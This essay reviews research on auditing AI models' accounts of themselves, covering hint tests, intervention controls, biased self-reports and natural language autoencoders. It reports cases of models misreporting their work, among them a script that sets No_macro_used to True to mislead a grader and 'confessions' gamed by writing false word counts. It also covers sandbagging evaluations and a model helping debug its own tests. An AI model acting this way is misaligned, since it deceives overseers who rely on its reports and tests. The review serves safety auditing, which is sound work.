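Karvonen and colleagues therefore run each prompt ten times with the hint and ten times without it. They count the hint as having mattered if it raises the share of answers that agree with it by at least 50 percentage points, and as not having mattered if it changes that share by 15 points or less. They leave out the cases in between. If the model chose B nine times with the hint and twice without it, the difference would be 70 points, and the auditor could count the model's denial as false without knowing whether it was a lie or a mistake. If it chose B nine times with the hint and eight times without, the auditor would accept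 the denial.

The same test catches false admissions. Karvonen and colleagues gave models stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with an opinion from the user. The models gave a verdict and then explained it. The researchers ran the test before and after training the models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. The table shows how often the models attributed their verdict to the user's opinion.

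| Explainer | When the opinion had mattered | When it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading either model's conversation | 100% | 100% |

Training appeared to make the smaller model much more candid, but its explanations cited the opinion almost as often when the opinion hadn't affected the verdict. Opus 4.8 had no part in the verdicts, but its explanations were equally uninformative because they cited the opinion every time. An auditor who chose Opus 4.8 for its independence could not have learned from its explanations which verdicts the opinion had affected, but could have found out by rerunning the prompts.

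### Switching off a feature

The auditor can also run this check on the model's internals. Suppose the model's account of its acid reflux diagnosis is that its feature for the user's suggestion drove it. The auditor subtracts the activation's component along that feature's direction, then runs the remaining layers. If the account is right, the model should become less likely to diagnose reflux. The auditor can also replace the information instead of deleting it, for example by changing the activation to what it would be if the user had suggested an ulcer, and see whether the diagnosis changes to match.

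Interventions like these are one of four procedures that Barez and colleagues recommend for validating a model's account of itself. Another is to compare the account with results from other tools, such as by checking whether a probe can find the information that the model claims to have used. They also recommend rewording and repeating the question to see whether the account stays the same, and checking whether the model's stated confidence matches how often its accounts are right.

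Some of these procedures work better than others against a model that is hiding something. A model that denies a hidden goal however the question is worded will pass the consistency check. Checking whether its confidence is justified requires correct answers from another method, and the other tools may also miss things. Much therefore depends on the interventions, whose results are easy to misread.

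Interfering with a network often changes its output, whatever the interference was aimed at. Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes a *variable-specific* standard of evidence, under which researchers compare each favourable result with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the variable, and count only the excess over the control as evidence.

Eftekharizadeh applied this standard when testing whether a model uses a hint to explain its answer. The models read that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then had to explain why they chose it too. Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the model's next-word predictions by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had chosen a different option shifted them by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting outside activations,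 whichever option the hint had named, so the first shift is weak evidence that the explanation drew on the hint.

In another test, on Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recorded almost perfectly which option the hint had named. Deleting it had only 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint itself, though this was reliably more than the effect of deleting a random direction with similar statistics. In a stricter control, a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the deletion effect. The standard requires that share to be clearly below half, so the result failed. Two other models also failed. A fourth passed on one measure, but the intervention had changed its activations several times more than the controls had, which could explain the difference.

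A failed control leaves the claim unestablished but doesn't disprove it, because the explanation may still use the hint in a way that these interventions missed. An auditor who uses weak controls risks appearing to confirm a model's account when the model has named an irrelevant feature. Strict controls reduce that risk, but they will also leave some true accounts unconfirmed.

### Which explanations hold up

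Karvonen and colleagues extended the hint test to behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for something unexpected in them. The investigator then edits the prompt to find the cause, typically running 5 to 15 experiments for a total of $1 to $2.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program that contained a random number function. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. Removing the surrounding program made almost no difference. But when the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, which showed that the original names had caused it.

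In another case, a test contradicted the model's own reasoning. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and attributed the choice to the show's popularity in its reasoning. But the show was first on the list, and moving it to the end reduced the count to 4 out of 30.

The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would substantially change the behaviour, then tested whether an explanation helped another model answer them. The scores use the same measure as those for the deception probes, where guessing gives 0.5.

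Given only the conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 on questions about Gemma. With any of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the tools, and one cut its score from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier auditing experiments, perhaps because a planted flaw often shows up as something unrelated to the conversation.

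Without special training, the subject models' own explanations didn't help either. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ordinary self-explanations did help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference, since the earlier study mostly covered decisions based on tables of facts, while theirs covered strange behaviour in open-ended conversations. Strange behaviour is closer to what an auditor needs to explain.

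Narrow predictions held up best. After training on the measured results of such experiments, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the user's opinion would change its verdict in 82% of the cases where it did and 9% of those where it didn't. Before training, it predicted a change every time. The larger Qwen model, trained on investigations it had run on itself, came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score on new cases, although the study found no sign of privileged access in the smaller models it tested for this. The self-investigation result favours the view that tests matter more than sources, because the model proposed the hypotheses but reruns determined which were right.

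Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run the edited prompt doesn't need a prediction of the result. Explanations are most valuable when no such experiment is available, for example when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test without saying so. The researchers regard their questions as a stand-in for these harder ones. A method that fails on the easy questions probably can't be trusted on the hard ones, but success on the easy questions is weaker evidence that it can be.

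### Claims that are hard to test

A denial gives the auditor very little to test. If a model says "I have no hidden goal", the auditor has no particular sentence to delete or feature to switch off. The denial does imply that the model won't pursue a hidden goal in any conversation, but each test covers only one. If a goal affected one conversation in 10,000, an auditor would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected conversation, and would still have to recognise it. If the model hid the goal whenever it suspected a test, a larger sample wouldn't help. Testing therefore adds little to a denial, which was already weak evidence.

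A model can also mislead an auditor with claims that pass every test. Suppose it attributes the reflux diagnosis to the patient's heartburn, diet and age. The auditor removes each in turn, and the diagnosis becomes less likely each time. All three reasons are genuine, but the auditor has used the available time on them and never removed the user's suggestion. A blind spot or a habit of giving respectable reasons would have the same effect as a deliberate omission. Catching a false reason doesn't reveal the true one either. An auditor who showed that popularity didn't explain the choice of *Phineas and Ferb* would still have to think of the show's place on the list as a possible reason.

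The obvious remedy is to get hypotheses from other sources too. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had found the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers expect a leading model could nearly always guess roughly the right cause of an unexpected behaviour in 10 to 100 attempts.

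If they are right, the subject has less power to steer an investigation, but its account is also a less useful source of ideas. However, guessing from behaviour only works once somebody has noticed the behaviour. If a goal has not yet affected anything visible, an outside model has nothing to explain, and a remark by the subject or an odd feature may be the only lead.

### When the subject works on its own tests

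A test removes the need to trust the explainer only if the auditor can trust whoever writes it, runs it and interprets the results. In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each response showed the behaviour being tested. The choice of judge matters little for the mistake about random numbers, which anyone can check, but it matters more for a subtle kind of deception.

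Anthropic disclosed in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had helped with its own evaluation. Staff were short of time and relied heavily on the model, through the programming tool Claude Code, to help interpret results, fix faults and "debug its own evaluation infrastructure". An accountant would call this a self-review threat, and also a self-interest threat if the model had goals to protect.

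Anthropic acknowledged that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It added that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It believed the risk had not been significant with Opus 4.6, because models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals" and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It said it was monitoring the problem and developing mitigations, but did not describe them there.

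In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog review of the model's card, thezvi reports that the policy researcher Peter Wildeford objected that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had carried out too much of the evaluation. The reviewer shared this concern. He would probably have accepted the release after proper testing, but thought there had been too little time to do that testing.

The lack of evidence is the weaker of Anthropic's two reasons, because it depends at least partly on tests that the model may have influenced. In the earlier worked example, the chance of misalignment started at 10%, and a clean result on a test that missed 30% of misaligned models and cleared 90% of sound ones lowered it to 3.6%. If half of the misaligned models that the test would have caught could tamper with it unnoticed, the test would miss 65% of all misaligned models, and a clean result would lower the chance only to 7.4%.

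The argument from training methods doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns the starting probability. If that were 1%, a clean result would lower it to 0.3% without tampering and 0.7% with it. Anthropic's case therefore depends mainly on its belief that its training rarely produces such goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives an outside view of both reasons. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It saw an unredacted version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the model was relatively unlikely to have dangerous goals and that Anthropic had found no evidence of them.

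But METR was uncertain about the further claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. It thought the model might recognise artificial test scenarios, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. This uncertainty matters for the system card's argument, because finding no problems is reassuring only if the tests would have detected any that existed.

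METR also learned from Anthropic that one of the experiments, on completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. METR then thought it slightly more likely that other experiments contained undetected errors, which can occur without any sabotage. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the code Opus 4.6 had helped to debug.

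A developer could check the test code after the subject has repaired it. Barez and colleagues suggest checking automated interpretability systems by planting activation patterns designed to fool them. A developer could similarly run a model with a known flaw through the repaired tests. This would expose a general fault in the tests, but not a change that affected only the subject's own results. Someone other than the subject would have to read the code to find such a change.

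## Whether models' accounts of themselves err in their own favour

An auditor can't test everything a model claims about itself, so has to decide how far to believe the untested claims. That depends largely on whether the model's errors tend to favour it. If the model misdescribes flattering and unflattering facts equally often, the auditor can treat its account as imprecise and allow for that. If the errors mostly make the model look safer than it is, the conflict of interest does real damage, however accurate the account is on average.

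### Three explanations and the errors each predicts

Confabulation is the simplest explanation of a model's false account of itself. If it is the cause, the model's errors should have little to do with whether the truth is embarrassing, and an outsider who reads the same conversation should make similar errors.

A false account could also come from a habit of self-description that the model learned in training. Models are trained on a lot of text about AI assistants, and then on human ratings that reward the ways of talking about themselves that people like. The habit would usually favour the model, but it wouldn't depend on the consequences of a particular admission. If training had rewarded apologies, the habit could even make the model's account of itself too unfavourable.

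Strategic misreporting requires more of the model, because it must understand, at least to some degree, that the truth would harm its goal. Its errors should be concentrated on facts that would harm that goal if reported, and should become rarer when reporting those facts would do no such harm.

| | Confabulation | Learned habit | Strategic misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing influences, compared with harmless ones | Admitted about as often | Admitted less often | Admitted less often if that protects the goal |
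| Effect of removing the cost of an admission | None | None | More admissions |
| False admissions | Common, and shaped by the question | Common where training rewarded contrition | Rare, unless they serve the goal |
| What might help | Training for accuracy | Different rewards, or a correction for the average bias | Checks that don't rely on the account |

The same model could do all three on different occasions.

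### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Most of the evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When training by reward led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. These results established that models leave out real influences, but any of the three explanations could account for the omissions.

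Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Relying on some of the hints would look much worse than relying on others, so the study is a rough test of whether models hide what is embarrassing. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged a text hint that changed the answer. For the first measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the second, a keyword search counted any mention, and three other models judged the unclear cases.

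| Source of the suggested answer | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keyword search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key left in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

If models concealed embarrassing influences in their reasoning, we would expect the stolen answer key to rank last for disclosure. It ranks first on one measure and second on the other. The two measures disagree badly about the professor hint, so most of the ranking is unreliable, but both put the two rule-breaking hints near the top. The wording may have contributed to this, because the hint about unauthorised access explicitly told the model to use the information.

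A model might still hide the hint's influence only from the user, and final answers did mention the hint much less often than the reasoning. By keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that the question included an instruction to select one option, and an answer that does so doesn't need to list influences. The figures also combine all the hints, so they don't show whether models omit the embarrassing ones more often.

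Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints it was given but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. People show the same pattern when they blame others for their failures and take credit for their successes. But a misleading hint also gives the model more to discuss than a correct one, because it conflicts with the model's own working.

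*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, an October 2026 replication, found that all eleven of its models sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, though the size of the effect varied about tenfold. With complex hints, which take some working out, unmentioned use almost disappeared. The clear exception was Qwen3.5-122B, where it remained 17 percentage points above the rate without a hint. Whether a model leaves a hint unmentioned therefore seems to depend heavily on how easily it can use the hint. That fits confabulation better than strategic concealment, since a model would have as much reason to hide its use of a complex hint as of a simple one. It also means that even a model with a motive to conceal would find some influences hard to keep out of its reasoning.

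### Embarrassing and harmless reasons compared

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, made a more direct comparison. They asked three models for 50 top-five lists, each of which nearly always contains a certain item. For example, Einstein appears in over 99% of lists of the greatest scientists of the 20th century. The researchers then planted a sentence at the start of the model's private reasoning that told it to leave the item out. Some of the sentences gave an extreme reason, that the model hates humans. Others gave a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. Either kind worked, and the items now appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model. When the researchers asked why an item was missing, the models gave the planted reason at these rates:

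| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% | 30.2 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% | 53.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 13.2 points |

All three models gave the reason much less often when it made them look bad. They usually gave a respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. Errors unrelated to embarrassment would not produce this gap, so confabulation alone is a poor explanation of the whole result, though it could explain a large part. Even when the reason was plausible and not embarrassing, Qwen3-8B left it out 86% of the time, so embarrassment accounts for few of its omissions, but it accounts for most of Qwen3-235B's.

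The comparison has a weakness, because a model inventing a reason for leaving out Einstein might guess the pseudoscience explanation by chance but would never guess hatred of humans. Hao and colleagues could check this by showing the finished list to a model that never saw the planted sentence and counting how often it guesses the plausible reason. Models are also trained, for good reasons, to avoid repeating hateful text, which may explain some of the gap.

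They also found that Qwen3-8B's activations aligned with directions for sycophancy and dishonesty while it wrote false explanations, and they take this as a sign that the behaviour is systematic. But the highest correlation with the sycophancy direction was 0.56 for extreme reasons and 0.54 for plausible ones, and the highest with the dishonesty direction was 0.41 for both. Since the alignment was almost the same for both kinds of reason, these directions don't seem to measure an effort to hide something shameful.

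Blandfort and Pawar found that models also lean in their own favour when nobody plants anything. On six tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates for themselves that averaged 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. The difference shrank to 9 points when they could see the exact test questions. On a test of ability, where a high score reflects well on them, models rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is less secure than the claims they had fixed in advance.

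Two of their other results suggest that models deny faults out of habit rather than to protect themselves. On PropensityBench, a benchmark of dangerous behaviour under pressure, models gave the same constant denial about every named model, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general. A model that wanted to protect itself would have little reason to deny its rivals' faults. The researchers also tried a survey method for sensitive subjects, in which respondents report only how many items on a list are true, so that no single admission is visible. It revealed no hidden knowledge where direct questions had failed. A model that was hiding known faults to avoid exposure should have included them in its count, unless it distrusted this method too.

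A similar bias affects how models judge what they have just done. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which covers ten leading models, finds that a model often rates an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier action. The effect is strongest for actions the model has actually just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models. Tests on fixed transcripts, including those that change only the named author, will therefore often underestimate it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) traces models' favouritism towards themselves to which model they take themselves to be, and links it to a learned association between the self and what is good. Either bias could arise without the model having a goal that favourable ratings would serve.

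### Errors against the model

Models also make false statements that reflect badly on them. One example is the ordinary Llama that admitted to habits it had never learned. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no implanted flaw that confessed to specific and sinister goals. The goals shared a theme of maximising engagement and collecting data, but their details depended largely on the question. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) similarly found that changing the framing altered what models reported about their own state, even though the state stayed the same.

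Models are also quick to blame themselves once someone has shown them a mistake. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify an answer written by a teenager, then learned which one it was and explained their choice. They blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. One especially self-critical model mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but stereotyping also influenced its judgments more than any other model's. It identified the right fault, but there was no sign that this improved its judgment.

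The favourable predictions and the ready apologies may both come from imitating a well-mannered assistant, which would expect to behave well and apologise when it hadn't. A deliberate strategy would explain the apologies less easily. A model might admit small faults in order to be trusted about larger ones, but it would gain little by confessing to sinister goals it doesn't have.

Some errors become rarer as models improve, as we would expect if they came from a lack of ability. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a prediction by editing the text so that the prediction would change, and larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. But in Young's hint experiments, size explained only about 7% of the variation in how often models acknowledged the hints. Blandfort and Pawar detected no gain in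 self-knowledge between small models and the leading ones. Greater ability may help a model identify the words its answer depends on without making it more likely to disclose them.

### The No_macro_used case

One case from Anthropic looks more like strategy. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer sequences of commands, for a task. It used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of its script. Its written output didn't mention a grader. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that an explainer built from a copy of the model produced text from its activations that described reasoning about a presumed grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead that grader.

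The script shows that the variable is false, and the error favours the model. If the explainer is right, the model also had a purpose that it kept out of its written reasoning, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed it.

The case is weaker evidence of a model that lies about itself. The variable stands at the top of the script, so the model probably set it before writing the macro, and it could be a sincere plan that the model then failed to follow. The only evidence against this is the reading of the activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that such readings contain false claims at a substantial rate. Nobody had asked the model to explain its workings either, so the variable is a false statement about its work rather than a false self-explanation. Even a deliberate trick needn't serve a lasting goal, because training that rewards whatever gets past a grader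 will strengthen such tricks.

In another of their cases, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, as if the tool had produced it. This too was a false report that hid an awkward fact. But the model seems to have worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer, as a separate analysis of its features confirmed. Signs of deception appeared in the activations only as it wrote the answer, so the researchers think it was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

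Other evidence makes it less likely that the macro case was an isolated one. In a simpler test, the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though without that prompt it always gave an odd one. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section on the model covering up wrongdoing, with examples involving a permissions workaround and access to the correct answer. In the card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* offers some reassurance, noting that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that Anthropic considers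 the final model "greatly improved", though not completely free of deceptive behaviour.

### The developer's interest

A flattering account may also serve the model's developer, which decides which answers to reward and benefits when its product describes itself as safe and honest. If raters favour calm replies when a model is asked "Do you have hidden goals?", training will produce calm replies whether or not they are true, even if nobody at the company plans this. The company is also less likely to investigate a reassuring error than an alarming one.

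The secondary interest in Thompson's definition would then belong to the developer, and the model would be like a press officer who reads out a statement without knowing whether it is true. The objection that language models have no interests does not rule out a conflict of interest here, because the developer has interests. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained their model not to reveal its hidden objective, but rewarding pleasant answers could have a similar effect by accident.

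We have little direct evidence of how large this effect is. Blandfort and Pawar think models mainly repeat a general picture of AI assistants from the text they learned from, and note that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Models from six developers gave similar accounts of themselves, which is evidence against the influence of any one company's messages but not against that of an interest all developers share. A developer could measure its own influence by asking a model the same questions before and after the training stage that shapes its character, and comparing both sets of answers with the model's behaviour at each stage. If the favourable bias appeared only after that training, outsiders would have good reason to treat the model's assurances as the company's own.

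### Whether training can keep the account honest

Although training can make a model's account of itself less truthful, developers have also tried to use training to make it more truthful. OpenAI trains models to write a *confession* after the main answer. The confession lists the objectives the answer should have met, states whether it met them, and mentions any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a failure.

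Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is then the easiest way to earn the reward. The judge can be imperfect, as long as it accepts a true admission more often than a false denial. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of some other length, a trick much like the macro variable. But its confessions to the same judge became more accurate during training and ended near 100%, because the judge could easily confirm a miscount once the model had pointed it out.

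The argument is weaker for the flaws that worry an auditor most. If the judge accepts 95% of true admissions and 60% of false denials, the reward favours confession. But a goal that affects one conversation in 10,000 leaves the judge almost no evidence, so the judge might accept 99% of false denials and still doubt some true admissions. The reward would then favour denial.

Confession training made models more likely to state clearly that they had misbehaved, and the remaining failures came more often from confusion than from intentional misbehaviour. That fits confabulation, but the results have a similar limit. Confessing carried no penalty in these tests, so they can't show what a model would do if it expected an admission to lead to retraining. Confessions seemed to get worse on an evaluation that tests whether a model underperforms on purpose after learning that a high score would prevent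 its release. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to avoid a high score. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but the reason is what an auditor would most want to know. They also acknowledge that a model might answer questions honestly but stay silent about anything nobody thought to ask.

Training models to be honest about small matters may still help with larger ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes also began to admit hidden objectives. The paper instead proposes putting the honest reporter in add-on weights that are switched off during the model's normal work. Developers could then make the reporter flag suspected problems as readily as they liked without changing the model people normally use. The reporter would still get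 most of its information from the subject model's own weights.

Honest training could also go out of date when later training changes the model. The June 2026 study *Introspective Coupling* gives some reason for optimism. Its Qwen model's explanations usually followed accidental changes in behaviour, even though the training labels stayed fixed. The researchers then deliberately changed the behaviour by mixing in other kinds of training. One kind used warm, empathetic conversations, which make models more inclined to agree with users, and the explanations followed this change too, without new labels.

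The model's explanations also matched new behaviour. The researchers taught the model answers to nonsense questions, without any examples of how to explain them. For 90.5% of these questions, it then correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answer. It did so for 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. If this worked for real flaws, a model that picked up a bad habit late in training could report it without having seen examples of how to explain it.

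This training depends on two conditions that a hidden goal might not meet. First, the labels must agree with the model's current behaviour most of the time. When the researchers randomly corrupted the labels, the effect survived with 70% of them correct and collapsed at 60%. If the errors always favoured the model instead, it might simply learn to make the same errors. Second, the behaviour has to vary. If removing a hint almost never changes what the model does, the model can score almost perfectly by always predicting no change, and it learns nothing about itself. The same would happen with a goal that rarely affects its behaviour.

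The authors caution that all this may fail in a model that learns to deceive, and their measurements suggest how. When they changed the trained model's activations, both its behaviour and its explanations shifted. The correlation between these shifts was 0.89 if training had penalised changes in behaviour, but 0.53 if it had not. If an ordinary training choice can weaken the link that much, a model under pressure to conceal might break it. The authors recommend checking the link before treating explanations as evidence, which an auditor could do by repeating the measurement on the model under review.

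### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies both how embarrassing an influence is and what the model would lose by admitting it. Hao and colleagues varied only how embarrassing the influence was. Blandfort and Pawar tried changing models' incentives but say that this couldn't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. A better experiment would vary both factors independently. It would use influences that researchers have confirmed by removing them and rerunning the model, and it would match embarrassing and harmless ones for length, prominence and ease of use. It would also need separate evidence that the model can report each influence, such as the model reporting it in another setting.

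For half of the questions, the model would learn that admitting the influence leads to retraining, and for the other half, that nobody acts on the answer. The researchers could put this information in documents the model comes across while working, as the studies of models that protect other AIs did, so that it doesn't look like an instruction. The invented rates below show how often a model would admit the influence under each explanation.

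| Influence and cost of admitting it | Confabulation | Learned habit | Strategic misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no cost | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Harmless, leads to retraining | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Embarrassing, no cost | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Embarrassing, leads to retraining | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The two middle rows matter most. A model with a flattering habit would hide an embarrassing influence even when admitting it had no consequences, while a strategic model would hide a harmless one if admitting it meant retraining. A real model would probably do some of both, and the sizes of the two effects would indicate how much each explanation contributes.

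Ordinary models may have no goal worth protecting, so the researchers should also test a model organism with a known goal. Its builders should not have trained it to deny the goal, because it might then hide the goal out of trained habit rather than to protect it. The experiment would also fail if the model recognised it as a test, because the model could then admit everything and give false accounts only in a real audit.

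## Whether an explainer built from a copy of the model counts as outside

In the macro case, the explainer that described a plan to mislead the grader had started as a copy of the model. Researchers often build explainers this way because a copy can already use the model's activations, which is also why Llama and its sibling described Llama's features about equally well. But a copy also starts with the model's habits, gaps and goals. If the model's account of itself is biased in its own favour, an auditor needs to know whether further training removes that bias from the copy.

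### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic call their explainer a *natural language autoencoder*. Its two parts both start as copies of the model being explained. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the *reconstructor* turns those paragraphs back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

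The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It doesn't receive the conversation that produced the activation. The reconstructor receives only the verbaliser's text.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers compare this with the error they would get by always guessing the mean activation, h̄:

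share of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A share of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and a share of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the share would be 0.70.

Training has two stages. An untrained copy writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so in the first stage Claude Opus 4.5 reads many snippets of text and summarises what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

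In the second stage, the verbaliser writes its own descriptions, and training rewards those that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style, but nothing in the loss requires the text to be true or even readable. The trained autoencoders explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

### Why a copy might be more candid than its original

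Fraser-Taliante and colleagues give two reasons for an auditor to prefer the verbaliser over asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test. A model that answers a follow-up question can reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't drawn at the time, whereas the verbaliser works from only one activation. The model's answer also depends on its honesty. The verbaliser is rewarded for how completely it describes the activation, so it may report honestly even where the model would not.

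Ordinary training rewards answers that people like, whereas the verbaliser loses reward if it leaves out anything that makes up a noticeable part of the activation. It also knows little that would help it protect the subject. Its prompt describes the task as part of an important investigation of a language model, but doesn't identify the model or explain what will follow from the result.

However, the incentive to mention a goal is weak when the goal is rarely active. If a goal accounted for 20% of the variance in the activations where it was present, but was present in only one in 10,000, a verbaliser that never mentioned it would lower the share of variance explained from 0.70 to about 0.69998. About 95% of the text used to train the Claude autoencoders resembled ordinary pretraining text, so an assistant's goals had few occasions to appear.

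Reinforcement learning can also only strengthen what the verbaliser already writes sometimes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained verbalisers to name words that other models were concealing. They avoided positions where the verbaliser almost never named the word, because it would have had no reward to learn from there. A copy that had inherited a complete refusal to mention a goal could go uncorrected for the same reason.

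A shared blind spot causes a different problem. Because the reconstructor is also a copy of the model, the loss doesn't reward the verbaliser for stating what the reconstructor would fill in anyway. Take the model that wrongly treats New York as a capital. Its activation on "NYC" contains the mistake, but the verbaliser may only need to write "New York" for the reconstructor to supply the mistake itself. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the text never mentioned capitals. Similarly, if both copies had inherited a goal that affects how the subject handles recipes, the word "recipe" might be enough to reconstruct part of the goal's effect on the activation, whereas a reconstructor without the goal would need the text to describe it.

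A copy may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with an implanted trigger for bad behaviour. The model may be unable to name the trigger even though other tools can detect it. The researchers don't know whether an autoencoder would find it.

But a verbaliser can state some things that the original model can't. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a piece of prose and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read a verbaliser's descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself. The verbaliser started as a copy of Qwen, so training had made available information that Qwen had but couldn't report.

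Better reconstruction didn't always produce a more useful account. As training went on, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a text's period and about how Qwen had solved mathematics problems. Because space was limited, the verbaliser may have replaced these details with others that helped the reconstructor more.

### What the subject left unsaid

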